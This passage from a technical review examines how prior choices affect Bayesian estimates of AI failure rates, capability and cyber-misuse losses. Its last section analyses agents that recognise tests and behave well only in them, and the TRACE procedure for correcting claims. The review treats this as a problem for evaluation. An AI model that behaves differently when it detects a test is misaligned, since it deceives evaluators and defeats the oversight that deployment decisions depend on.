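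Few people have an opinion about the parameter a, but the analyst can translate it into the probability, judged before the test, of seeing 1,000 clean episodes. At the tipping point, this probability is about 40% with a prior strength of 10. Someone who would have given a clean record a much lower chance should not accept the decision to deploy. But this probability depends on the path, and would be 23% with a prior strength of 1. Finding no tipping point along one path is weak reassurance, because another path may have one.

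The evaluator can also calculate how many clean episodes would satisfy the rule under each prior. It would take about 1,920 in total under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 2,994 under the uniform prior. The other two priors in the running example already satisfy the rule. About 2,000 more clean episodes would therefore lead to the same decision under all four priors, although the estimated failure rates would still differ a hundredfold.

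### The highest and lowest answers in a set

When the analyst has a set of priors in mind and no particular path through it, the natural summary is the range of the output. If Γ is the set of allowed hyperparameters, the range is

$$S(\Gamma)=\max_{\xi\in\Gamma}F(\xi)-\min_{\xi\in\Gamma}F(\xi).$$

In the Sobol example, the prior mean ranges from 0 to 0.02 and the prior strength from 1 to 19. Across these ranges, the mean failure rate after 1,000 clean episodes runs from 0 to 373 per million. These bounds depend on the ends of the ranges but not on how probable the values between them are.

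Imprecise probability represents belief with a set of priors, so an event has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Suppose an analyst fixes the prior strength at 2 and allows every prior mean between 0 and 1. After 1,000 clean episodes, the posterior mean failure rate lies between 0 and about 0.2% (2/1002). The probability that the rate exceeds one in 1,000 lies between 0 and 74%, so whether the 5% rule allows deployment depends on the prior. After 10,000 clean episodes, the upper probability falls to 0.05%, and the rule allows deployment under every prior in the set. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply imprecise probability to the reliability of language models.

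### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes robustness from conservatism. A robustness analysis measures the gap between the two bounds, while a conservative one checks only whether the worse bound is acceptable. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, is meant for safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor.

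The assessor doesn't give a full prior. Instead, they divide the possible failure rates into intervals with end points $0=y_0<y_1<\dots<y_J=1$ and state a probability $p_i$ for each interval. Many priors fit these statements. Suppose the software has completed n independent runs without a failure, and let φ be the lowest probability, over all those priors, that it will also complete the next N. Salako and Muhammad prove that φ and a critical failure rate $y_*$ are the unique solution of two equations:

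$$\phi=\frac{N+n}{n}(1-y_*)^N$$

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_{i<j}(1-y_i)^{N+n}p_i+(1-y_*)^{N+n}p_j+\sum_{i>j}(1-y_{i-1})^{N+n}p_i}{\sum_{i<j}(1-y_i)^{n}p_i+(1-y_*)^{n}p_j+\sum_{i>j}(1-y_{i-1})^{n}p_i}$$

Here j is the interval that contains $y_*$. The worst prior puts all of each interval's probability on the point closest to $y_*$. A failure rate well above $y_*$ would probably have shown up in testing, so the clean record is strong evidence against it. A rate well below $y_*$ poses less danger in future runs. The critical rate $y_*$ is the most dangerous because it is low enough that testing can miss it but high enough to cause failures later.

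Consider an assessor of the running example's agent who is 90% sure that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 and will say nothing more. There are then two intervals, with $y_1=0.0001$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, and the critical rate lies in the upper one. For n = N = 1,000, let $u=(1-y_*)^{1000}$. The first equation gives φ = 2u, and the second becomes

$$2u=\frac{0.9\,(0.9999)^{2000}+0.1u^2}{0.9\,(0.9999)^{1000}+0.1u}.$$

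The solution is u ≈ 0.44, so $y_*$ is about 0.00082 and φ is about 0.88. The chance of a harmful action in the next 1,000 episodes is therefore at most 12%, whatever the rest of the assessor's prior is. If the assessor put the remaining 10% of the prior on a failure rate of 1, that chance would be only 9.5%, because the clean record would rule that rate out.

For the next million episodes, φ is practically zero, because the assessor hasn't excluded a failure rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate a failure would be almost certain. Salako and Muhammad also cover software that may have no faults at all. If the assessor gives a 90% probability to a failure rate of zero, the lowest probability of no failure is 97.4% for the next 1,000 episodes and 90.1% for the next million. The figure for the next million is barely above the original 90% because the worst prior puts the other 10% on a rate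 of about seven in a million, which is too low for 1,000 clean episodes to provide much evidence against it.

This caution greatly increases the number of test runs needed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for a 99.01% probability that the next 46 will succeed. When Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals of the failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, the required number rose to 46,861. With one failure on record, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor states only a probability that the software is fault-free, a single failure reduces φ to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it.

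Salako and Muhammad answer that a result of zero is not too cautious, since it shows which unfavourable claims the evidence has not ruled out. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of intervals very important. Their approach also needs an assumption about how failures occur, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed conservative results. For an agent whose failures come in clusters, 88% would therefore be too high a lower bound.

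### Searching a set with one sample

In a model without such formulas, finding the highest and lowest outputs usually requires many chains. Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026), in *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, avoid this by measuring the change in the posterior with the Fisher divergence. When only the prior changes, this is

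$$\text{FD}(\xi)=E\left[\big\|\nabla\log\pi_0(\theta)-\nabla\log\pi_\xi(\theta)\big\|^2\right],$$

where the average is over draws from the base posterior. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope in each parameter, so the measure is the average squared difference between the slopes of the two log priors. The unknown constants disappear when the analyst takes slopes, and the calculation needs neither new chains nor importance weights.

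For normal, gamma, beta and many other priors, the measure is a convex quadratic function of the hyperparameters when the analyst writes them in a standard form called natural parameters. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so the analyst has to check only the corners. Odnoblyudova and colleagues applied this to a seven-parameter model of 62 years of June temperatures from Kilpisjärvi, Finland. The model's 14 prior hyperparameters give 16,384 corners, but the priors were independent, so checking 28 corner settings was enough. The search was about 1,000 times faster than a general-purpose optimiser, which took about as long as the original chain.

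The worst prior that Odnoblyudova and colleagues found was narrow and far from the base prior, but it hardly changed the model's temperature predictions. The Fisher divergence covers the whole posterior, including parts that may not matter for the output. Its raw value is hard to interpret, so they recommend using it for comparisons. An analyst could use it to find the worst corner, then run a new chain there to compute the output.

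This could still fail in the running example. In log-odds, the Fisher divergence between the posteriors that two beta priors give after a clean record is close to the squared difference between the priors' values of a. Moving from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.01, 0.99) gives 0.98, while moving from Beta(0.01, 0.99) to Beta(0.0001, 0.9999) gives only 0.0001, even though both changes lower the mean failure rate by a factor of 100. Odnoblyudova and colleagues prove that their measure limits changes in the mean, but only for posteriors whose log density keeps curving downwards in the tails, and here the log density is almost a straight line in the lower tail. If the analyst uses the failure rate itself instead of log-odds, the divergence from any of the four priors to a prior with a different a is infinite.

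### When the set is too wide

A bound is useful only if the set of priors excludes extreme ones. Suppose the analysts agree that the prior mean is 1% but accept any prior with that mean. After 1,000 clean episodes, the posterior mean can be anywhere from 0 to 1%. The upper end equals the prior mean because one allowed prior puts all its probability on 1%, and no data can change that prior.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that the problem can be much worse for continuous data. They compute the highest and lowest posterior values of the quantity of interest across all models within a small distance of the analyst's own. Under mild conditions, the range between these bounds covers practically every value the quantity could take, however small the distance and however much data there is. Two analysts with almost identical models could therefore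 see the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

The result depends on very precisely recorded data. If measurements have many decimal places, the original model gives the exact observed values a tiny probability. A slightly altered model can put a little extra probability on those values and fit the data far better. Since the altered model can also imply a different answer, the analyst can obtain almost any conclusion by choosing the alteration after seeing the data. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem applies more generally and does not appear to be mainly due to Bayesian methods.

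*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that a small change in the prior causes a proportionately small change in the posterior, provided that both changes are measured with suitable distances. According to the paper, this is compatible with brittleness because the stability result compares only priors that are close to each other, while priors that share a few summary numbers, such as a mean, can be very different.

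Restricting the set of priors helps in the running example. The assessor was 90% sure that the rate was at most one in 10,000, which rules out the prior concentrated on 1%. The highest possible posterior mean then falls from 10,000 to about 139 per million, which limits the expected annual loss to about $70,000.

Pass-or-fail results have only two possible values, and Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of outcomes is finite. But inference that is robust in this mathematical sense can still depend heavily on the prior. An earlier example put 10% of the prior's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero. Moving 1% of the uniform prior's probability there changes no event's prior probability by more than one percentage point. Yet after 1,000 episodes without a failure, this change raises the probability of a zero failure rate to 91% and lowers the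 mean failure rate from 998 to about 90 per million.

The effect is so large because the clean record had a probability of only 1 in 1,001 under the uniform prior, while an agent that never fails was certain to produce it. According to *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025), the constants in such stability results typically depend on the evidence, which is the probability of the data under a prior. When the evidence is small, a stability guarantee may allow very large changes.

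### Describing risk without a single probability

All the bounds so far rely on a likelihood, which is hard to specify for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express such risks because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He says the uncertainty about catastrophic risks from AI comes mostly from ignorance.

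Lohn illustrates the difference with a die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. Its Plausibility is 4/6, which is 1 minus the share of sides known to be blank. Someone who judged only by the three visible sides would give a star a probability of 1/3.

He records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. This can change how a disagreement looks. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief:

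| Group | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked either group the extra questions. Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief.

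Converting to a probability also involves an assumption much like a prior. Lohn divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which in effect splits the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. Splitting the ignorance evenly would give the concerned group a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Combining experts' views requires further choices. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each assigns the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If each instead assigns the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule for combining evidence gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility. Another rule treats the experts' conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that these differences are an important shortcoming and that Belief may be no easier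 to estimate accurately than probability.

He recommends that policymakers keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. For the agent with 1,000 clean episodes, asking about the evidence would separate failure rates the tests have ruled out from much lower rates they couldn't detect.

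## What prior checks on models of AI evaluations have found

No published analysis appears to apply both Sobol indices and reweighting to a model of catastrophic risk built on AI evaluations. Researchers have run narrower checks on models of benchmark scores, and one team has measured how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a set of cyber-risk models. In most of the benchmark checks, the prior hardly mattered, but the data included plenty of successes and failures. None of these checks separately covered tests without failures, where the prior matters most.

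### Estimates of capability and reliability

HiBayES, the framework by Luettgau and colleagues, takes counts of correct answers and returns a posterior for the success rate in each domain. In their first example, 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet give posterior means of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. The log-odds of success in the two domains come from a shared normal distribution, whose spread has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks but don't report results under alternative priors.

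A prior predictive check would have flagged that scale. The two success rates differ by about 1.8 in log-odds, and the prior assigns a probability of less than one in a million to a gap that large. Because the example had thousands of answers, the prior narrowed the estimated gap between the rates by less than one percentage point.

A prior scale of 0.1 would do much more harm in a small evaluation. Suppose a system answers 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, a gap of 40 percentage points. With a scale of 0.1, the model would shrink the estimated gap to about two points, whereas a scale of 1 would give roughly 27 points. Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, so anyone who copies the example's priors into such an evaluation should try other scales first.

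Descriptions of a prior can be a poor guide to its effect. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative", and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe the same priors as non-informative. Yet one of these priors nearly rules out the difference in the data, which a reader would not expect from either description.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied their priors. Their model, HIP-LLM, takes the number of correct answers on each of two coding benchmarks (MBPP and DS-1000) and two reading benchmarks (BoolQ and RACE-H), along with weights for how often users bring each kind of task. Because it uses a set of priors instead of one, it returns upper and lower bounds on the success rate and on the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure.

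Each domain in HIP-LLM has an average success rate μ and a prior strength ν, which controls how closely the benchmarks in that domain cluster around μ. The prior on μ is Beta(a, b), and the prior on ν is a gamma distribution with shape c and rate d. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let a and b range from 1 to 12 and c and d from 1 to 25, then varied one hyperparameter at a time.

Changing a or b mainly moved the bounds up or down, while changing c or d mainly made them wider or narrower. This is because a and b influence μ, the value towards which the prior pulls each estimate, while c and d influence ν, the strength of that pull. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that assessors should choose a and b with particular care, since these express how optimistic the assessors are.

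They also found that d affected the width more than c did. The way they narrowed the ranges probably explains part of this. The prior mean of ν is c/d, so it runs from 0.04 to 25 imaginary tasks across the full ranges. Restricting d to values from 18 to 25 lowers the maximum to 1.4, which removes all the strong priors. Restricting c to the same values leaves the maximum at 25 and removes only weak priors. The strong priors cause most of the spread, so narrowing d has more effect.

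Even the strongest of these priors is weak compared with the data. With ν at 25, the prior gets 9% of the weight for MBPP, which has 257 tasks, and 0.7% for RACE-H, which has 3,498. The reported bounds may also be slightly too narrow, because the baseline calculation samples 160 settings of the four hyperparameters per domain instead of searching for the extremes. If the settings are uniform and independent, the chance that at least one of the 160 falls near a particular corner, within the outer tenth of all four ranges, is 1.6%.

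In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, 1,900 simulated outcomes and the correct task weights, the posterior median ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% depending on the prior. The widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%, so changing the prior moved the median by much less than the ordinary statistical uncertainty.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that the prior's influence largely disappears with 19,000 outcomes, as theory predicts. But some of the published numbers must be wrong, because in two of the three comparisons the whole range of medians lies below the 90% interval that should contain it.

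### Predictions from at most 31 results

Ergun and colleagues tested priors on much smaller samples and compared the predictions with held-out outcomes. Their beta prior takes its mean from public records and has a strength of only 2, so after n outcomes, any change in the prior mean shifts the prediction by 2/(n + 2) of that change. After 31 outcomes, raising the prior mean from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the predicted success rate by only 4.8 percentage points.

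They then replayed the same data under different priors, for 79 system-benchmark pairs and eight random splits of each benchmark's questions. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The third column is a weighted average over six sample sizes from 0 to 31.

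| Prior mean | Prior strength | Score over all sample sizes | Score after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From public records | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| From public records | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| From public records | 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| From public records | 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.242 | 0.175 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.232 | 0.174 |

The prior mean made almost no difference after 31 outcomes when the prior had a strength of 2. Starting from public records was also no better than starting at 50%. The prior strength mattered more, because a prior with a strength of 32 still has 51% of the weight after 31 outcomes. Ergun and colleagues chose a strength of 2 after repeatedly examining the same 79 pairs, so the table probably makes that choice look slightly better than it would on new data.

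The Brier score suits ordinary benchmarks, but it would hide much of the prior's influence on estimates of rare failures. Suppose all 31 outcomes are successes. With a prior mean success rate of 0.9, the predicted chance of failure on the next task is 0.6%. With a prior mean of 0.1, it is 5.5%, nine times as high. If the true failure rate were 1%, predicting 5.5% would add only 0.002 to the expected Brier score.

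Ergun and colleagues published the counts behind their replays, so other researchers can try their own priors. *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (2026), a paper for two machine-learning workshops, is also about public records.

### The penalty in METR's time horizons

In March 2026, METR corrected a faulty penalty that had acted as a prior, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. The correction shows that a prior can change a widely quoted result. It doesn't show the full sensitivity to the prior, because METR was fixing an error rather than comparing defensible priors.

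A penalty that was too strong would explain why the estimates fell. The penalty pulls the slope β towards zero, which makes the success rate decline too slowly as tasks get longer. If a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, the curve implies a 50% time horizon of

$$2^{\,1.386/\beta}\ \text{hours},$$

where 1.386 is the log-odds of 80%. With a slope of 0.53 the horizon is 6.1 hours, and with a slope of 0.60 it is 5.0 hours, or 19% less.

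The estimate for a system that completes only 20% of one-hour tasks would move the other way, from 9.8 to 12.1 minutes. A mistake in the penalty can therefore distort both the individual estimates and the trend from older to newer systems. Estimates for the most capable systems are the most vulnerable to such a mistake, because these systems fail too few of the available tasks for the data to determine the slope well.

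### Expected losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further than the capability models by estimating harm. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one, the expected annual loss is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

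The input from AI evaluations is the hardest task that a system can solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the values of the factors at each level of difficulty, assuming attackers had a system that could solve tasks that hard. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five different experts.

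The researchers fitted beta distributions to the estimated probabilities and PERT distributions, a related family, to the other quantities. They then drew values from one expert's distributions at a time and multiplied them to get a loss. This is forward simulation and not a Bayesian update, since the benchmark score only selects which expert estimates to use, and no step multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the test results. Running more tests would therefore not narrow the experts' distributions.

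To find which factors caused the uncertainty in the loss, the researchers computed Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of the output changes when one input is known. They found that all four factors contributed to a similar degree. This is unsurprising for a product of four uncertain numbers. If the factors were independent and their logarithms were normal with equal variances, each would have a delta of about 0.18.

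Delta measures how much uncertainty comes from each factor, given the distributions the experts supplied, so this result doesn't show whether the estimated loss would change under different priors. If all the experts underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of ten, every delta would stay the same and the expected loss would be ten times too low.

The study comes closer to a prior check in the small-business ransomware scenario, where the researchers replaced the human experts' distributions with the language model's. The two agreed fairly well on probabilities, with an average difference within 6%. For the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower.

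In the full model, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases the loss were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's. If we treat each set of estimates as a prior, then the prior dominates the output in this scenario. The other eight scenarios rely on the language model's estimates, and nobody has repeated the comparison for them.

The width of the experts' ranges mattered too. With the best AI systems available in late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven scenarios but fell in two: espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the falls partly to the language model's view that AI tools would get in the attackers' way, and partly to its narrower, more symmetric ranges. The mean of a PERT distribution is

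$$\frac{\text{lowest}+4\times\text{most likely}+\text{highest}}{6}.$$

Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 both with and without AI. A range of 1 to 100 gives a mean of 23.5, while a range of 5 to 20 gives a mean of 10.8. The narrower range would therefore reduce the expected loss by more than half without any change in the most likely value. An analyst could detect this effect by giving both scenarios ranges of the same relative width and recomputing the difference between them.

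The choice of benchmarks is a further assumption. The researchers considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for scoring. They acknowledge that neither of the two they kept measures social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or information. Yet the estimated increase in loss from the AI systems of the time was largest for phishing, which depends on social engineering. That estimate therefore relies heavily on an untested link between solving hacking exercises and deceiving people. The researchers describe their numbers as illustrative and advise against using the exact values for decisions.

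A proper sensitivity analysis could use the existing simulations and would take fairly little extra work. Computing the expected loss separately for each expert would show how much the result depends on who answered. Reweighting the stored draws would show the effect of changing one factor's distribution, provided the draws cover the new distribution. Including the choice of benchmark would be harder because it would require new expert estimates.

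### What if the test tasks differ from real use?

All the prior checks above hold the likelihood fixed, including its assumptions about how test results relate to behaviour in deployment. If those assumptions are wrong, an estimate can be badly biased even when every reasonable prior gives nearly the same answer.

The mix of tasks is a simple example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the share of reading tasks that resembled RACE-H, a set of high-school comprehension questions, instead of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o answered 91% of the BoolQ questions correctly but only 55% of those from RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. These accuracies imply the following success rates on reading tasks:

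| Share of RACE-H tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

Changing the task mix moves GPT-4o's success rate by 28 percentage points, while changing the prior in the simulation with 1,900 outcomes moved the estimate by less than one. The baseline analysis sets the weights in proportion to each benchmark's size, which doesn't measure what users ask for. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge this and present the weights as placeholders for real usage data.

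The accuracies are also inconsistent with the published overall estimates. With the baseline weights, they imply an overall success rate of about 68% for GPT-4o and 80% to 81% for the other three systems. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 80% to 87% for all four and rank GPT-4o second. Their priors are far too weak to explain a gap of at least 12 points for GPT-4o, so either the accuracies or the overall estimates are probably wrong. Comparing the posterior with the raw success rates exposes this error, which varying the priors would not have done.

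Ergun and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample can still make their model's predictions wrong, even though the prior mean has little effect on them. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of the easier half of a benchmark and 50% of the harder half, for an overall rate of 70%. If all 31 observed outcomes come from the easier half and 28 are successes, the model predicts a success rate of 85% with a prior mean of 0.1 and 90% with a prior mean of 0.9. The two predictions are close to each other, but both are at least 15 points too high.

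Their own tests could not reveal this kind of error. They split each benchmark's questions at random, so the observed and held-out questions came from the same source. They would need outcomes from real use to test whether results carry over to it.

### Repeated and related prompts

Treating related results as independent gives the data too much weight, which also makes the prior look less important than it is.

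Luettgau and colleagues found strong dependence between repeated runs of the same task in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They ran each task ten times per system, and for most tasks the system either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the success rates of individual tasks follow a beta distribution with peaks at 0 and 1, ten runs of one task provide less information about the overall success rate than 2.5 independent runs would.

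They therefore compared different likelihoods, which tests an assumption that changing the prior cannot test. One model was binomial, with adjustments for each task, and another was beta-binomial, which lets success rates vary more than the binomial does. They scored the models with the widely applicable information criterion, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data. The beta-binomial model did better, and they recommend it for evaluations of agents.

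HIP-LLM's data contain a similar pattern. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 either one or three attempts at each of MBPP's 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% of tasks with one attempt and 49.4% with three, where a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 47.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85%. The small increase means that Claude nearly always solved or nearly always failed a given task. In a beta-binomial model, the correlation between attempts at the same task is about 0.94, so three attempts provide barely more information than one.

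They also studied the effect of memory by asking a system 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, during which the stored conversation grew to about 201 kilobytes. To represent the resulting dependence, they raised the assumed accuracy from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5% and recomputed the bounds. The bounds rose smoothly, and they concluded that the model was reasonably robust.

That test changes the success rate but keeps the answers independent, so it misses the main effect of dependence. With 300 independent answers and an accuracy of 91.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the correlation between answers in the session were only 0.05, the 300 answers would give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the margin would be about 13 points. A better test would simulate correlated answers and check how often the model's intervals contain the true success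 rate.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sets out a procedure, called TRACE, for checking whether a claim based on test results still holds in deployment. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour under test, $P_D$ the rate in deployment, and ED the first minus the second. A claim that the deployment rate is at most a limit τ becomes false when

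$$\text{ED}<P_T-\tau.$$

Suppose the limit is 1,000 failures per million episodes and the tested rate is 200 per million. The claim becomes false if the deployment rate exceeds the tested rate by more than 800 per million. The procedure also covers the opposite claim, that a rate is at least τ. This matters for capability tests, where a system might perform worse than it would in real use.

The running example shows why varying the prior can't detect this problem. Suppose the agent recognises a certain share of test episodes and never takes a harmful action in those. In the remaining test episodes, it fails at the same rate θ as in deployment. If r is the share it recognises, the likelihood of 1,000 clean episodes is

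$$\big(1-(1-r)\theta\big)^{1000}.$$

The table gives the approximate posterior mean of the deployment failure rate, in failures per million episodes.

| Share of tests recognised | Beta(1, 1) prior | Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The estimates under the two priors differ by a factor of 100 in every row, so the prior check gives the same result no matter how many tests the agent recognises. If the agent recognised every test, the 1,000 episodes would provide no evidence about deployment, and the posterior would equal the prior.

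A record with some failures can be even more misleading because the choice of prior then seems unimportant. After five failures in 1,000 episodes, the four priors in the running example all give estimates of 5,000 to 6,000 per million. But if the agent recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in them, its failure rate in deployment would be around 50,000 per million. An analyst who checked only whether changing the prior changed the estimate would be reassured by a figure about ten times too low.

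The test results alone can't determine r, because an agent that rarely fails and an agent that recognises most tests can produce the same record. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as signs of recognition in the agent's reasoning or a comparison between obvious tests and more realistic ones. Until that evidence is available, r is one of the assumptions to vary, along with the prior mean and strength.

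Under the TRACE procedure, evaluators use such evidence to restrict the original claim, then publish both versions with the reason for the change. If behaviour differs enough between testing and deployment to reverse a claim, they withdraw it for deployment and keep it only for test conditions. If the difference only weakens the claim, they state the direction and approximate size of the change. If they can't tell, they specify what further evidence would settle the question. *The Evaluation Differential* also recommends repeating the validation over time, because the cues that reveal a test and the methods for detecting whether a model recognises one both change.
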